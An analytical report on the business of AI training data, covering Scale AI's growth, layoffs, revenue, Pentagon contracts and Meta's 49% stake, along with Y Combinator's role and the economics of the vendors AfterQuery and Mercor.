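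In January 2023 Scale laid off 20% of its staff. It had about 700 employees before the cut, according to VentureBeat, which cited the news site Insider, so about 140 people lost their jobs. Scale had employed about 450 in February 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI unicorn ScaleAI, valued at $7.3 billion, lays off 20%* (2023), so it had grown by more than half in under a year. Wang blamed a change in the wider economy, which he called "something I failed to predict", as quoted in Business Standard's *We are laying off 20% of workforce*.

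OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which it trained by much the same method as InstructGPT, about six weeks before the layoffs. Scale had been supplying data for that method since 2019 and was among the companies with the most to gain from the rush that followed. The layoffs may have mainly affected teams that did not work on language, but they suggest that Wang did not foresee how large the new business would become, or how quickly.

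### Outlier and the specialists

OpenAI had told the InstructGPT contractors to skip questions that called for expertise they lacked. That was acceptable for a first experiment, but not for a lab that wanted its chatbot to answer questions about tax or organic chemistry, because the model most needed correcting on those questions.

Remotasks, Scale's platform for annotators in Asia and Africa, had grown through work such as drawing boxes around objects in images. It kept the work for carmakers, but for language work Scale came to rely on another subsidiary, Outlier, which recruited people for their knowledge. Goldman reports that by May 2024 these included academics with doctorates, lawyers, accountants, poets, novelists and people fluent in particular languages. Job listings offered about $30 to $60 an hour.

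The tasks changed as well. Some Outlier workers rated chatbot replies, as the 2019 annotators had, while others started from a model's draft. Wang described specialists correcting and improving a model's first draft of, for example, a research paper. The draft probably saves less time than a model's first pass does in lidar labelling, because finding the flaw in an argument can take a specialist an hour.

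Wang told Goldman that experts took the work for the chance to have "truly society-level impact", though the pay must have mattered too. Scale, which had once competed by finding cheap workers, now had to recruit expensive ones with scarce knowledge.

### AI labs become the main customers

By May 2024 generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, accounted for 90% of Scale's business, according to Goldman. Scale's workers helped to train and test models for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere. Wang said that nearly every major language model was "built on top of our data foundry", his name for Scale's service. The customer list supports much of this claim, though Wang had a commercial interest in making it. AIwire's *Can Scale Become the ‘Data Foundry’ for AI?* (2024) contrasted this shift with the slow progress of self-driving cars, which had proved harder to make safe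 than people expected when Wang started the company.

A method that had needed 40 people turned into such a large business partly because the data goes out of date. Ouyang and colleagues described collecting comparisons on the current best model, training a new reward model on them, and repeating the process, so a lab that keeps improving its models keeps needing new comparisons. ChatGPT also brought many more companies into the market, and each wanted its own data. The work also moved into harder subjects, where every hour costs more. At $60 an hour, Scale's 2024 revenue would have paid for about 180 teams the size of InstructGPT's.

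Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Expects to More Than Double Sales to $2 Billion* (2025) put that revenue at about $870 million, citing people familiar with the figures. The Information gives the same number from documents that investors saw. The investment firm BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the previous year's revenue at $335 million, so revenue had grown by 160%, the same rate a Scale spokesman gave.

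Other published figures are very different because they are run rates. Asplund estimated a run rate of $760 million for 2023, more than twice the year's actual revenue. Both can be right if sales rose steeply towards the end of the year. Bloomberg Law reports a run rate of $1.5 billion at the end of 2024. Steady growth from $760 million to that level would have produced about $1.1 billion in revenue that year, but Scale took in $870 million. Either Asplund's estimate was too high or most of the growth came late in 2024.

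Scale had told investors to expect more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024. It fell about 15% short and also missed its profit target, according to The Information. In May 2024 Wang told Goldman that he expected Scale to be profitable by the end of the year.

In May 2024 Scale closed a $1 billion round at a valuation of $13.8 billion. Accel led the round, as it had in 2017. Wang (2024), in *Scale's Series F*, described the 2024 round as a mix of primary and secondary shares. Existing shareholders receive the money from secondary shares, so Scale itself received less than the full $1 billion. The valuation was about 41 times the previous year's revenue, down from 73 times in 2021.

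In its announcement, Scale AI (2024) named OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Morgan Stanley, General Motors, the Toyota Research Institute and the US Army among its customers. Meta and Amazon were new investors, so Meta was already a customer and a shareholder a year before it bought 49% of the company.

By April 2025 Scale expected $2 billion in revenue for the year. It was also close to arranging a sale of about $150 million in employees' shares, mostly to existing investors, that would value the company at about $25 billion.

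### Why the Pentagon bought from a labelling company

Wang grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where his parents were scientists at the national laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He has said that a trip to China in 2019 persuaded him to work on national security. Scale began selling to the US Defense Department in 2020, and its first government products dealt with geospatial data, such as satellite images.

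Scale needed few new skills for this. Picking out aircraft on a runway from above is much the same job as picking out cars at a junction, and Scale had already learned to combine several kinds of sensor data in its work for self-driving companies. Taking on the whole labelling job probably helped too, because that suits an agency with many pictures and few machine-learning engineers. In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Scale used satellite images to find damaged buildings and passed their locations to humanitarian groups.

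Scale also tried to become better known to government officials. In May 2021 it hired Michael Kratsios, who had been the US government's chief technology officer in the first Trump administration. In January 2022 it won an agreement worth up to $250 million that let federal agencies buy its tools. That figure is a ceiling on orders, so it is a poor guide to what agencies spent. Later that year Scale opened an office in St. Louis, where the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, has a large base.

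In 2023 Scale's government work expanded into language models, as its commercial work already had. That May the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps adopted Donovan, a Scale program that uses a language model to search military documents and answer questions about them, and Scale installed it on a classified network. In August the company supplied the testing platform for a White House-backed public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, where visitors tried to make chatbots misbehave. In February 2024 the Defense Department gave Scale a one-year contract to test language models for military use.

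Testing a language model is similar to labelling data for one. A test is a set of questions with answers or grading criteria that experts have written. A training set can look exactly the same, but the developer keeps the test questions out of training. Scale already paid specialists to write and grade answers for OpenAI, so it could do the same for the Pentagon with military questions. It also had a reason to be careful about whose tests it ran, since its largest customers were the labs whose models it would be grading.

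In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial firms, chose Scale to lead Thunderforge, a project that uses AI to help plan the movements of ships, aircraft and other equipment. Microsoft and the weapons maker Anduril were among its partners, and the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to use it first. The work was very different from labelling, but it was a small part of Scale's business. Generative AI made up nine-tenths of that business in 2024, most of it for commercial customers, so the Pentagon probably did more for Scale's reputation than for its revenue.

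## What did Y Combinator contribute?

Y Combinator invests small sums in very young companies and gives them three months of advice, ending with a presentation to investors. Its directory covers more than 5,000 companies, and Y Combinator (2026) counted 1,441 AI startups among them in May. Scale was in the Summer 2016 batch. AfterQuery, another data vendor, joined in the Winter 2025 batch and grew even faster than Scale.

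Founders apply in writing and with a short video, and the accelerator's partners interview the ones they like. The partners often care more about the people than the plan. *Embark Trucks’ (W16) Road to IPO*, Y Combinator's account of choosing a self-driving company in 2016, praises the founders as a "team of builders" whose energy and commitment made their age irrelevant. The founders dropped their business plan during the programme.

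Y Combinator assigns each company it accepts a partner, who for Scale was Jared Friedman, and the company spends the batch trying to build something customers will pay for. The batch ends with Demo Day, when the founders give short pitches to a large audience of investors. They then join a network of alumni who advise each other and often buy each other's products. The network matters most to a company that sells to other businesses, because a new supplier has no reputation and another founder is more likely than a stranger to try its product.

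### What founders pay

In 2016, Y Combinator invested $120,000 in each company it accepted in return for a 7% stake, which valued each at about $1.7 million regardless of its business. Contrary Research, an investor research firm, reports that Scale raised $120,000 when it joined.

*A New Standard Deal* (Ralston, 2020) describes several changes to Y Combinator's investment terms. The earliest companies received about $20,000 for a 6% stake. By 2018 Y Combinator was paying $150,000 for 7%, but in 2020 it cut the amount to $125,000 for the same stake so that it could fund as many as 3,000 more companies.

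Y Combinator's stake in Scale could have covered its losses on thousands of failed startups. Later funding rounds shrink an early investor's share, and Y Combinator has not published how much of Scale it kept. If its 7% had fallen by half, the remaining 3.5% would have been worth about $480 million at Scale's 2024 valuation of $13.8 billion. That is the cost of about 4,000 investments of $120,000.

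Y Combinator now invests $500,000 in each company, in two parts. As Nathoo explains in *The Y Combinator Deal*, the first $125,000 buys a fixed 7%. The other $375,000 goes in through a safe, a contract Y Combinator devised in 2013 that gives an investor shares later, when the company first sells stock at an agreed price. This safe sets no price of its own and takes the best terms the company gives any other investor before then. If the next investors put in money at a valuation of $15 million, the $375,000 becomes 2.5% of the company, and the founders have given Y Combinator 9.5% in all.

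Walker (2025), in *The YC Deal Is Right in Line With Market SAFE Terms*, found that startups raising $500,000 from any investor in 2025 gave up a median of 7%, and concluded that Y Combinator's terms match the market. That comparison leaves out the second part of the deal. In Nathoo's example the founders give up 2.5 percentage points more than the median, and at a $30 million valuation the gap would be 1.25 points. Y Combinator charges no fees, and this extra equity is roughly what founders give up for its advice, introductions and name.

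In *The New Deal*, a post about an earlier version of its terms, Y Combinator said that most founders come for the advice and the network, not the money. Y Combinator has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for Scale, because Accel offered the founders $4.5 million in July 2016, while they were still in the programme. That was far more than Y Combinator's $120,000.

### Customers from the same network

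General Motors bought Cruise, a self-driving startup from Y Combinator's Winter 2014 batch, for $1 billion in 2016, a few months before Scale joined Y Combinator. Fortune's *Auto startups get a closer look after GM's latest $1 billion acquisition* (2016) quotes a more sceptical investor, Vivek Ladsariya of Fenox Venture Capital, on Varden Labs, a startup in the Winter 2016 batch that was building self-driving shuttles for university campuses. Ladsariya thought that even large carmakers were years from a driverless car and that a small startup could not have a viable business on its own.

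During the batch, Varden's founders found that campuses were less orderly than they had hoped. They switched to trucks and renamed the company Embark. It went public in 2021, and another self-driving firm, Applied Intuition, bought it in 2023.

By August 2018 Index Ventures had named seven self-driving companies that bought from Scale, and at least two of them, Cruise and Embark, had been through Y Combinator. Scale AI says in a customer story that Embark first labelled its own data, and that the work was tedious, expensive and prone to error.

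Such stories are advertising, and this one is weaker evidence than most. A preview copy of the page credits Embark's technical chief, Brandon Moak, with two sentences of praise that Index Ventures had already attributed to an engineer at Nuro, another customer. The preview may contain placeholder text. Index Ventures separately lists Embark as a customer, so there is better evidence that Embark bought from Scale than that it praised the company.

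Scale also recruited from Cruise, hiring Richard Ni, an early employee there, as its head of people in August 2018. According to Scale AI's *Scale Taps Early Cruise Employee Richard Ni as Head of People* (2018), Ni had been Cruise's first technical product manager after the General Motors purchase and had worked with its lidar team. He therefore knew what a buyer of labelled laser scans needed.

Y Combinator alumni outside the car business bought from Scale too. Airbnb was a customer by 2018, and Y Combinator also lists the payments company Brex, the grocery service Instacart and the freight company Flexport as customers.

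Y Combinator alumni probably mattered most at the start, when Scale had no track record. They explain much less of its later growth. Scale found many of its self-driving customers at a computer vision conference, and by 2019 it was selling to Apple and Toyota, companies too large to choose a supplier for its Y Combinator connections.

### Investors from the same network

Y Combinator also kept investing in Scale. Its standard terms give it the right to invest in a company's later rounds, and it co-led the 2017 round with Accel and joined the 2018 one. Y Combinator alumni invested too. Index Ventures names Drew Houston, chief executive of the file-storage company Dropbox, and Justin Kan, who had founded the video site Justin.tv with Cruise's Kyle Vogt. Dropbox and Justin.tv were both early Y Combinator investments.

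Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was another early backer and had a personal stake in Scale by August 2018. OpenAI placed its GPT-2 order with Scale the following year. The stake may have helped persuade OpenAI to consider Scale, but OpenAI also used other suppliers, and hired the InstructGPT contractors through both Scale and Upwork.

Other investors came from networks outside Y Combinator. Charlie Cheever had co-founded Quora, where Wang and Guo met. Peter Thiel created the fellowship Guo received and co-founded Founders Fund, which led Scale's 2019 round. Wang and Guo therefore had several sources of money and advice, and it is hard to say which of them came through Y Combinator.

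### AfterQuery

AfterQuery's three founders came to the data business from finance and software. Spencer Mateega and Danny Tang had started and sold a company together in high school, then roomed together at the Wharton business school. Mateega had interned at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, where Tang had also worked. Mateega met Carlos Georgescu at a summer programme run by Google, and the two later interned together at Meta. Mateega became chief executive and Georgescu technical chief.

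AfterQuery's founders first argued for their business using FinanceQA, a finance test they had written. Y Combinator's *AfterQuery* reproduces their launch pitch, in which they reported that language models failed 60% of the test's realistic daily tasks but improved significantly after some training on good data. The founders were selling such data as well as the test, but AI labs were by then paying specialists to fix the weakness they described.

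AfterQuery published the pitch on 10 February 2025, offering to assemble a team of professionals for each order and produce training data, human preferences or a custom test. A startup building a legal agent, for example, could order contracts with an expert's corrections marked on them, or recordings of someone doing routine tasks in legal software. AfterQuery also promised that customers would know who was making their data and what qualified them, whereas Scale had kept Remotasks off its website. A customer who needs a securities lawyer rather than someone to draw boxes is paying partly for who does the work.

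By April 2026, 14 months after launch, AfterQuery's revenue had passed $8 million a month, a run rate of more than $100 million a year. Scale did not reach that rate until early 2021, nearly five years after its launch. Timing probably explains most of the difference. Scale had to wait for language models to create most of its market, while AfterQuery started when AI labs were already splitting orders among many vendors and looking for more.

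AfterQuery had also expanded its product range. SiliconANGLE's *AI training data startup AfterQuery nabs $30M investment* (2026) describes sets of prompts and answers with an expert's step-by-step reasoning, software for measuring whether training has worked, and RL environments that imitate an office worker's computer. The work came from a pool of nearly 100,000 professionals. AfterQuery said its customers included "every leading AI lab".

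Most of the revenue seems to come from a few customers. Sacra estimates that the average contract is worth millions of dollars a year, and says prices depend on the difficulty of the subject and the amount of expert time required. Some accounts call the $100 million "annual recurring revenue", but that term suits software subscriptions better than these orders, which depend on what a lab wants its next model to learn and can stop if the lab changes its plans.

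AfterQuery's investors in April 2026 seem to have priced in that risk. Altos Ventures led a $30 million round, in which Y Combinator took part, that valued the company at $300 million. That was three times its run rate, whereas Scale's investors in 2019 had paid about 25 times recurring revenue. StartupIntros' *AfterQuery* (2026) reports that individuals from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also invested. Their employers are the kind of customer AfterQuery sells to, so they were well placed to judge the data, but they also have a personal interest in where those employers place their orders.

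On its standard terms, Y Combinator would have held a fixed 7% of the company before the round. The new investors bought 10%, which would have reduced that stake to 6.3%, worth about $19 million. Y Combinator had paid $125,000 for it little more than a year earlier. These figures leave out any new shares set aside for staff, the shares from Y Combinator's second investment, and those it bought in the round.

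In September 2026 news reports put AfterQuery's value at $3.2 billion, more than ten times the April figure. Gustaf Alströmer, the partner who worked with the company, called it the fastest in Y Combinator's history to pass $1 billion. Scale took three years from its launch to reach that value, while AfterQuery took at most about 19 months. If AfterQuery were still valued at three times its run rate, as it was in April, its run rate would have to exceed $1 billion.

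Some of the increase probably reflects investors' enthusiasm for data vendors in general. In the same month Snorkel AI, another supplier of training data, raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). In the spring, investors had put $43 million into Deeptune, which builds RL environments, and $25 million into Deccan AI within a few weeks of AfterQuery's round.

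### Smaller data companies

Y Combinator has backed other data-labelling companies, most of them far smaller than Scale. One was CrowdAI, Scale's early rival in labelling images for self-driving cars.

Two data startups from the Summer 2026 batch had one and two employees when Y Combinator (2026) listed them. Hebbian Robotics sells software that checks whether recordings of robots are good enough to train on. Magma helps companies sell their agents' traces, which are step-by-step records of what a software agent did during a task. Agents produce these records during their normal work, so Magma may not need many annotators.

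### Choosing good founders or improving them

The success of Y Combinator's companies does not show how much it helped them, because it picks them from a large number of applicants. If it picks well, its graduates will do better than other startups even if they learn nothing in the three-month program.

A fair test of an accelerator would compare companies just above and just below its admission cutoff. Suppose it ranks 1,000 applicants and accepts the top 20. Numbers 20 and 21 are nearly alike, so if companies just above the cutoff consistently end up larger than those just below it, the programme caused the difference. Some of the benefit may still come from the label, since an investor may fund a company only because it got in, whatever the founders learned.

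Nobody can run that test on a single company, but Scale's history offers some clues. Wang and Guo applied with an app for booking doctors, so the partners cannot have picked them for their labelling business. Embark's founders also dropped their original plan. Both cases are consistent with an accelerator choosing able people and expecting their ideas to change.

Summify's *Alexandr Wang* (2026), a machine-written summary of a July 2026 interview on Y Combinator's video channel, reports that Wang credited the accelerator's blunt feedback, and Friedman's advice in particular, for the move into data. Wang was speaking ten years afterwards, as the accelerator's guest. The 2016 accounts put more weight on the founders' exhaustion from phoning doctors, and the first product sold all kinds of human work. But Friedman did see an opportunity in the neglect of Mechanical Turk, so the advice was probably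 real, and it may have saved Scale some months.

CrowdAI went through Y Combinator in the same summer as Scale and was labelling driving images before Scale was, but it never came near Scale's size. Since both companies had Y Combinator's backing, the difference must come mostly from other factors, such as the founders' decisions and their access to larger investors.

Y Combinator's directory lists 1,441 AI startups, so one or two very large data vendors would not be surprising even if the accelerator had no special knowledge of data. A 2025 forum post, *Generative AI is not causing YCombinator companies to grow*, argued that the new models had not boosted growth among the accelerator's companies in general. Readers replied that models good enough to matter might have existed for only six months, and that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, had claimed record growth only for the Winter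 2025 batch. AfterQuery was in that batch, and its first $100 million came from selling to the companies that build the models.

Surge AI and Mercor, two of the largest data vendors, grew without Y Combinator. Both sell to the same labs as Scale, so a company could reach those customers without the accelerator's introductions. Y Combinator probably helped Scale most in 2016, when the founders had no product and Y Combinator alumni were among the first self-driving companies willing to try an unknown supplier.

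## How does a data vendor make money?

Mercor is the best-documented example of how a data vendor earns its gross margin, because financial documents it had prepared for investors reached the press in July 2026. The company began by finding Indian engineers for American startups and now recruits lawyers, doctors, bankers and programmers to make training data.

### From order to delivery

An order often starts with something a model does badly. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a Chinese account of Mercor, gives the example of a lab whose model keeps making mistakes in one kind of contract analysis, so the lab asks for new tasks and rubrics aimed at those mistakes. According to Mercor's guide for customers, the company proposes a volume and mix of tasks, then shows the lab the profile of each annotator it has picked.

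In one advertisement, Mercor sought lawyers with an advanced degree, native Mandarin and at least two years of practice in China. It offered $70 to $80 an hour for at least 20 hours a week over about two months. Applicants sent a CV, sat two interviews with an AI system and then did a paid trial.

Vendors usually start with a small batch, so that unclear instructions ruin a few tasks instead of hundreds. Alignerr, another company that recruits annotators, calls this stage calibration. Mercor tells new writers to do one task at a time until a reviewer approves their first task.

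In full production, a writer drafts the prompt, attaches any files and writes the rubric. In Mercor's task software, RL Studio, a reviewer then approves the task or sends it back for changes, and many projects add another round of quality checks. The lab receives the approved tasks. Some labs have the annotators work on the lab's own platform, which keeps the data out of the vendor's systems.

Suppose a lab orders 400 contract tasks from a vendor. Each takes six hours to write and two to review, so at $75 an hour, annotators' pay comes to $600 a task, or $240,000 in all. Twenty lawyers each working 20 hours a week would finish the order in eight weeks. If annotators receive two-thirds of the price, the lab pays $900 a task, or $360,000 in all, and the vendor keeps $120,000.

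### Who pays for rejected work

If reviewers discard 80 of the 400 tasks, the lab, the vendor or the writers bear the loss, depending on their contracts.

Mercor's customer guide says it charges a flat percentage on top of annotators' pay, whereas many rivals negotiate a price per task. Under Mercor's pay rules, annotators get paid for all their hours except in cases of fraud, spam or time spent not working, and a person has to review any deduction. Under these terms, the lab pays for failed drafts. A vendor that charges per accepted task has to pay for them itself, unless it also pays its writers only for accepted tasks. Alignerr does this on some projects, though it always pays reviewers by the hour.

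| Terms, with 80 of 400 tasks discarded | Lab pays | Annotators receive | Vendor keeps | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage on top of hourly pay | $360,000 | $240,000 | $120,000 | 33% |
| $900 per accepted task, writers paid hourly | $288,000 | $240,000 | $48,000 | 17% |
| $900 per accepted task, writers paid per accepted task | $288,000 | $204,000 | $84,000 | 29% |

In the last case the writers do 480 hours of work for nothing. A vendor that takes a percentage of pay also earns more when tasks take longer, and one with a fixed price earns more when annotators rush, neither of which the lab wants. Mercor's answer is that its customers can see who is working and for how long.

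Vendors also need cash up front. Mercor was paying contractors more than $14 million a week by May 2026, according to 周. If its customers paid 30 days after the work, Mercor would have to cover about $60 million in contractor pay in the meantime.

### Mercor's accounts

The Information reported from the documents that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. That puts 2025 revenue at about $361 million. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026) relays from the same report that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, and that its gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The article misreads the 70% as growth on the same period a year earlier. The Information compared half a year with a full year, so Mercor was growing much faster than 70% a year.

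At a 27% margin, customers paid $137 for every $100 that annotators earned, and at 33% they paid $149. The company's gross profit was about $97 million in 2025. If its margin was about a third throughout the first half of 2026, its gross profit for those six months was roughly $200 million.

Mercor had an interest in impressing investors, but the revenue figure is consistent with what the company has disclosed about pay. Two-thirds of $614 million over 26 weeks is $15.7 million a week, close to the $14 million or more a week that Mercor was paying contractors in May.

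### Two revenue figures

Doubling the first-half revenue gives $1.23 billion a year, but Mercor's chief executive, Foody, announced in July that the run rate had passed $2 billion in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*).

As with Scale's 2023 figures, both figures can be right because sales were rising quickly. June brought in about $167 million, leaving $447 million for the previous five months, or $89 million a month. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates a run rate of $760 million at the end of 2025, or about $63 million a month.

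Mercor's growth was uneven. If sales had risen by the same percentage each month from December's level to June's, the company would have taken in about $695 million in the half year, $80 million more than it did. If contractors had received two-thirds of June's revenue, they would have been paid about $26 million a week, far more than in May. Sales may have jumped in June, or June may have included products that needed less paid labour.

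The half-year total is better for comparing Mercor with another company's annual revenue, or for working out whether Mercor covers its costs. The run rate is more useful for judging how large the business had become by summer. Mercor told investors to expect a run rate of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026, and Sacra estimates that the run rate reached $3 billion by the end of October.

The estimates differed even more when Mercor was small. The Information puts its gross revenue two years earlier at $10 million, while Sacra puts its run rate at the end of 2024 at $34.6 million. An earlier Sacra estimate, in Asplund's *LinkedIn for data labelers*, was $50 million. Outside estimates of private companies' sales often vary this much.

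### A few large customers

About 91% of Mercor's first-half revenue, or $559 million, came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Mercor told investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with newer labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Its other customers spent a total of about $55 million. Its fundraising documents also named the financial companies Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi.

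A lab that buys this much can push for lower prices. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies partly to make their products interchangeable, and therefore cheaper. Anthropic is often a new vendor's first customer, and these vendors rely partly on money from their investors to keep going. OpenAI can also move work to the data team it is building.

Labs can also end a project at short notice. In November 2025 Mercor suddenly closed a project called Musen, which involved Meta's short videos and had a chat group of more than 5,000 people. Some of the contractors, who had earned $21 an hour, then received offers of $16 an hour on another project, according to Forbes interviews cited by 周. Mercor called the reporting inaccurate, and Foody later said the hiring material had described the work as temporary.

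Contractors bear much of this risk, so losing an order hurts the vendor less than the lost revenue suggests. If a customer responsible for a fifth of June's sales left, Mercor would lose $400 million a year in revenue, but it would also pay annotators about $268 million less, so its gross profit would fall by $132 million. The loss would still be serious, because Mercor would have to pay for the same salaries and offices out of a smaller gross profit.

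Vendors have some bargaining power too. Dagher cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market, and argues that their experience makes them expensive to replace. 周 claims that suppliers such as Mercor are beginning to get a stranglehold on OpenAI and Anthropic, because exclusive data can decide which lab has the better model.

Mercor's margins don't support a claim that strong, because a company with that much power over its customers would normally keep more than a third of what they pay. But the margin rose by six percentage points while orders were growing, when large buyers would usually get discounts. Labs probably wanted the data so quickly that they didn't press very hard on price.

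### What RL environments change

A vendor that sells expert hours has to pay for more hours to sell more. An RL environment is partly software, so the vendor can build it once and sell it several times.

Dagher's figure of about $300,000 for a close copy of a workplace chat program like Slack comes from a single person questioned for Barber and Denain's Epoch AI study. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive sale costs four to five times as much as a shared one. Ordinary website copies cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, according to Kourabi and Patel.

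If a vendor spends $200,000 building a copy of a chat program and sells it to one lab for $300,000, its gross margin is 33%, the same as Mercor's. Selling the same copy to a second lab at that price raises the margin to 67%, and a third sale raises it to 78%. If the vendor instead sold the copy exclusively to one lab for four and a half times the shared price, it would collect $1.35 million, a margin of 85%. These figures assume that $300,000 is the price of a shared copy, which Barber and Denain do not specify.

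The exclusive price is worth taking if the vendor expects fewer than four or five buyers, as most environment companies do. Kourabi and Patel describe these companies as young firms with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers, and say that most of them sell under exclusive contracts.

The tasks inside an environment still need a lot of human work. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, though unusually complex software work can reach $20,000. 周 describes a task in APEX-SWE, a software engineering test that Mercor built with the AI coding company Cognition. An engineer writes 500 to 1,000 lines of normal activity logs and hides 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them. The engineer also sets up chat records, monitoring tools and a reference fix. A vendor that charges by the task therefore has to hire more people as orders grow.

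Labs have a reason to pay for good tasks, because using a task costs more than buying it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that sells RL tasks, argue this in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They compare buying a few carefully made tasks with buying many cheap ones. Barber and Denain cite Mechanize's estimate that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. A $500 task would then cost the lab $2,900 in total and a $1,500 task $3,900, so the lab would spend about a third more for a task that cost three times as much to make. Mechanize benefits if labs believe this, but the argument holds whenever computing costs more than the task.

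Vendors also pay for computing, because they use models to generate material and to grade other models' attempts. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, says Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employees' salaries. Contractors receive two-thirds of revenue and the gross margin is the remaining third, so Mercor must count most of its inference spending as an operating expense, paid out of gross profit.

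Mercor has more than 400 employees, according to Sacra. If their salaries averaged $200,000, Mercor would spend about $80 million a year on salaries and $240 million on models. If it matched its June sales every month for a year at a 33% margin, it would make $660 million in gross profit, and spending on models would use up more than a third of that. Mercor still reportedly took in more cash than it spent in early 2026. A vendor that replaces annotators' work with models spends less on pay, but its spending on models also grows with its orders.

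### What investors pay for the revenue

In November 2026 investors valued Mercor at $20 billion. Scale's last valuation before the Meta deal was $25 billion, in an employee share sale it was arranging in April 2025. Each company's ratio of valuation to revenue depends on which revenue figure is used.

| | Scale, April 2025 | Mercor, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $25 billion | $20 billion |
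| Previous year's revenue | $870 million (29 times) | $361 million (55 times) |
| Latest run rate | $1.5 billion (17 times) | $3 billion (7 times) |
| Expected revenue for the current year | $2 billion (12.5 times) | about $1.9 billion (11 times) |

Mercor looks nearly twice as expensive as Scale by the previous year's revenue but less than half as expensive by run rate, because it was growing so much faster. Current-year revenue gives the fairest comparison, and by that measure the two are close. Mercor's current-year figure is an estimate of $614 million for the first half plus $1.25 billion for the second, assuming an average run rate of $2.5 billion between July and December. Scale's figure is the company's own forecast.

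Investors also became more cautious about Mercor as it grew. Contrary Research puts Mercor's run rate at $450 million in October 2025, when a funding round valued the company at $10 billion, or 22 times that rate. A year later the valuation had doubled, but the run rate had risen more than sixfold. The November round raised $750 million. Part of that went to employees selling their shares, but Mercor has not disclosed how much.

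### Software company or staffing agency?

Investors pay more for a dollar of software revenue than for a dollar of staffing revenue because a software company can serve another customer at little extra cost, and often keeps 70% or more of its revenue as gross margin. A large temporary-staffing agency such as Adecco keeps about 20%, and investors value it at less than one year's revenue. Mercor's investors value it at $20 billion, so they are not treating it as a staffing agency.

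In *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, gadallon compares Mercor with Upwork, where freelancers and clients find each other. Mercor picks and vets the experts itself and matches them to its customers' projects, which makes it more like an exclusive recruitment or outsourcing firm. In 2025, when Mercor's revenue run rate was $100 million, The Information warned against judging such startups' revenue the way investors had judged business software revenue.

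According to Sacra, Mercor's gross revenue is everything customers spend, including the money that passes to contractors. If Mercor counted only its own share, as a marketplace connecting buyers and sellers would, its first-half revenue would be about $200 million instead of $614 million. In November, investors valued Mercor at about 20 times its annual gross profit, based on Sacra's revenue run rate and a 33% margin.

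Foody argues that Mercor deserves the higher valuation because it has spent two years building infrastructure for training and testing models, and can now sell it to ordinary companies. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which had copied hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, which invested in the November round, told Riley that Mercor had built "something hard to replicate". Staffing agencies do not sell copies of software, and Mercor's margin is already well above Adecco's.

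Mercor reportedly expects a gross margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. At 56%, customers would pay $227 for every $100 of direct costs, which would be very hard to charge for recruiting and managing people. To reach that margin, Mercor would need to sell the same environments and tests many times over, or have models do much more of the work cheaply.

The revenue forecast is even more ambitious. According to 周, Mercor told investors that its revenue would reach nearly $69 billion in 2030, with 57% coming from the world's 2,000 largest companies. Revenue would have to multiply by about two and a half every year for four years, and most of it would come from a kind of customer that supplied less than a tenth of revenue in early 2026. At those margins, Mercor's gross profit in 2030 alone would be almost twice the value investors put on the company in November, so they evidently gave the forecast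 little weight.

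## Why did Meta buy 49% of Scale, and what happened to Scale afterwards?

In June 2025 Meta bought nearly half of Scale, at a valuation well above the $25 billion in that April's planned share sale. Scale announced the deal on 12 June, and Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale, put the price at $14.35 billion. Alexandr Wang, Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, left to run a new Meta lab devoted to "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer and a former Uber executive, became interim chief executive.

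### The price and who received it

Meta's purchase of 49% for $14.35 billion valued Scale at about $29.3 billion, more than double its $13.8 billion valuation in the 2024 funding round. Press reports put the price between $14 billion and $15 billion, partly because of rounding and partly because some appeared before the announcement.

Meta confirmed in its accounts for the second quarter of 2025 that its shares in Scale carry no votes, and added that it does not have significant influence over Scale's operations. The accounts list $13.79 billion of the price as an investment in shares. The other $560 million or so probably paid for something else, such as staff or services.

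Wilson Sonsini said that Scale would pass Meta's money on to shareholders and holders of vested equity, who would also remain part-owners. If Scale divided the cash in proportion to shareholdings, someone with 1% would have received about $143 million and kept about half a percent of the company. Lucy Guo, with about 5%, would have received about $700 million. If Y Combinator still held half of its original 7%, its payout would have been about $500 million.

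Meta paid about $2.1 billion more than 49% of Scale would have cost at April's valuation. It did so even though Scale was losing its founder and the shares had no votes, which usually lowers their price. Some of the money must have been for things other than a share of Scale's future profits, so the $29 billion valuation is a poor guide to what another investor would have paid.

### Why Meta stopped at 49%

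If Meta had bought control of Scale, US competition regulators would have reviewed the deal first. A non-voting minority stake needs no such review, according to Reuters' *Meta's $14.8B Scale AI deal seen as new test for AI partnerships* (2025). Meta had a particular reason to avoid a review, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sued to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and the trial had ended only 16 days before Scale announced the deal.

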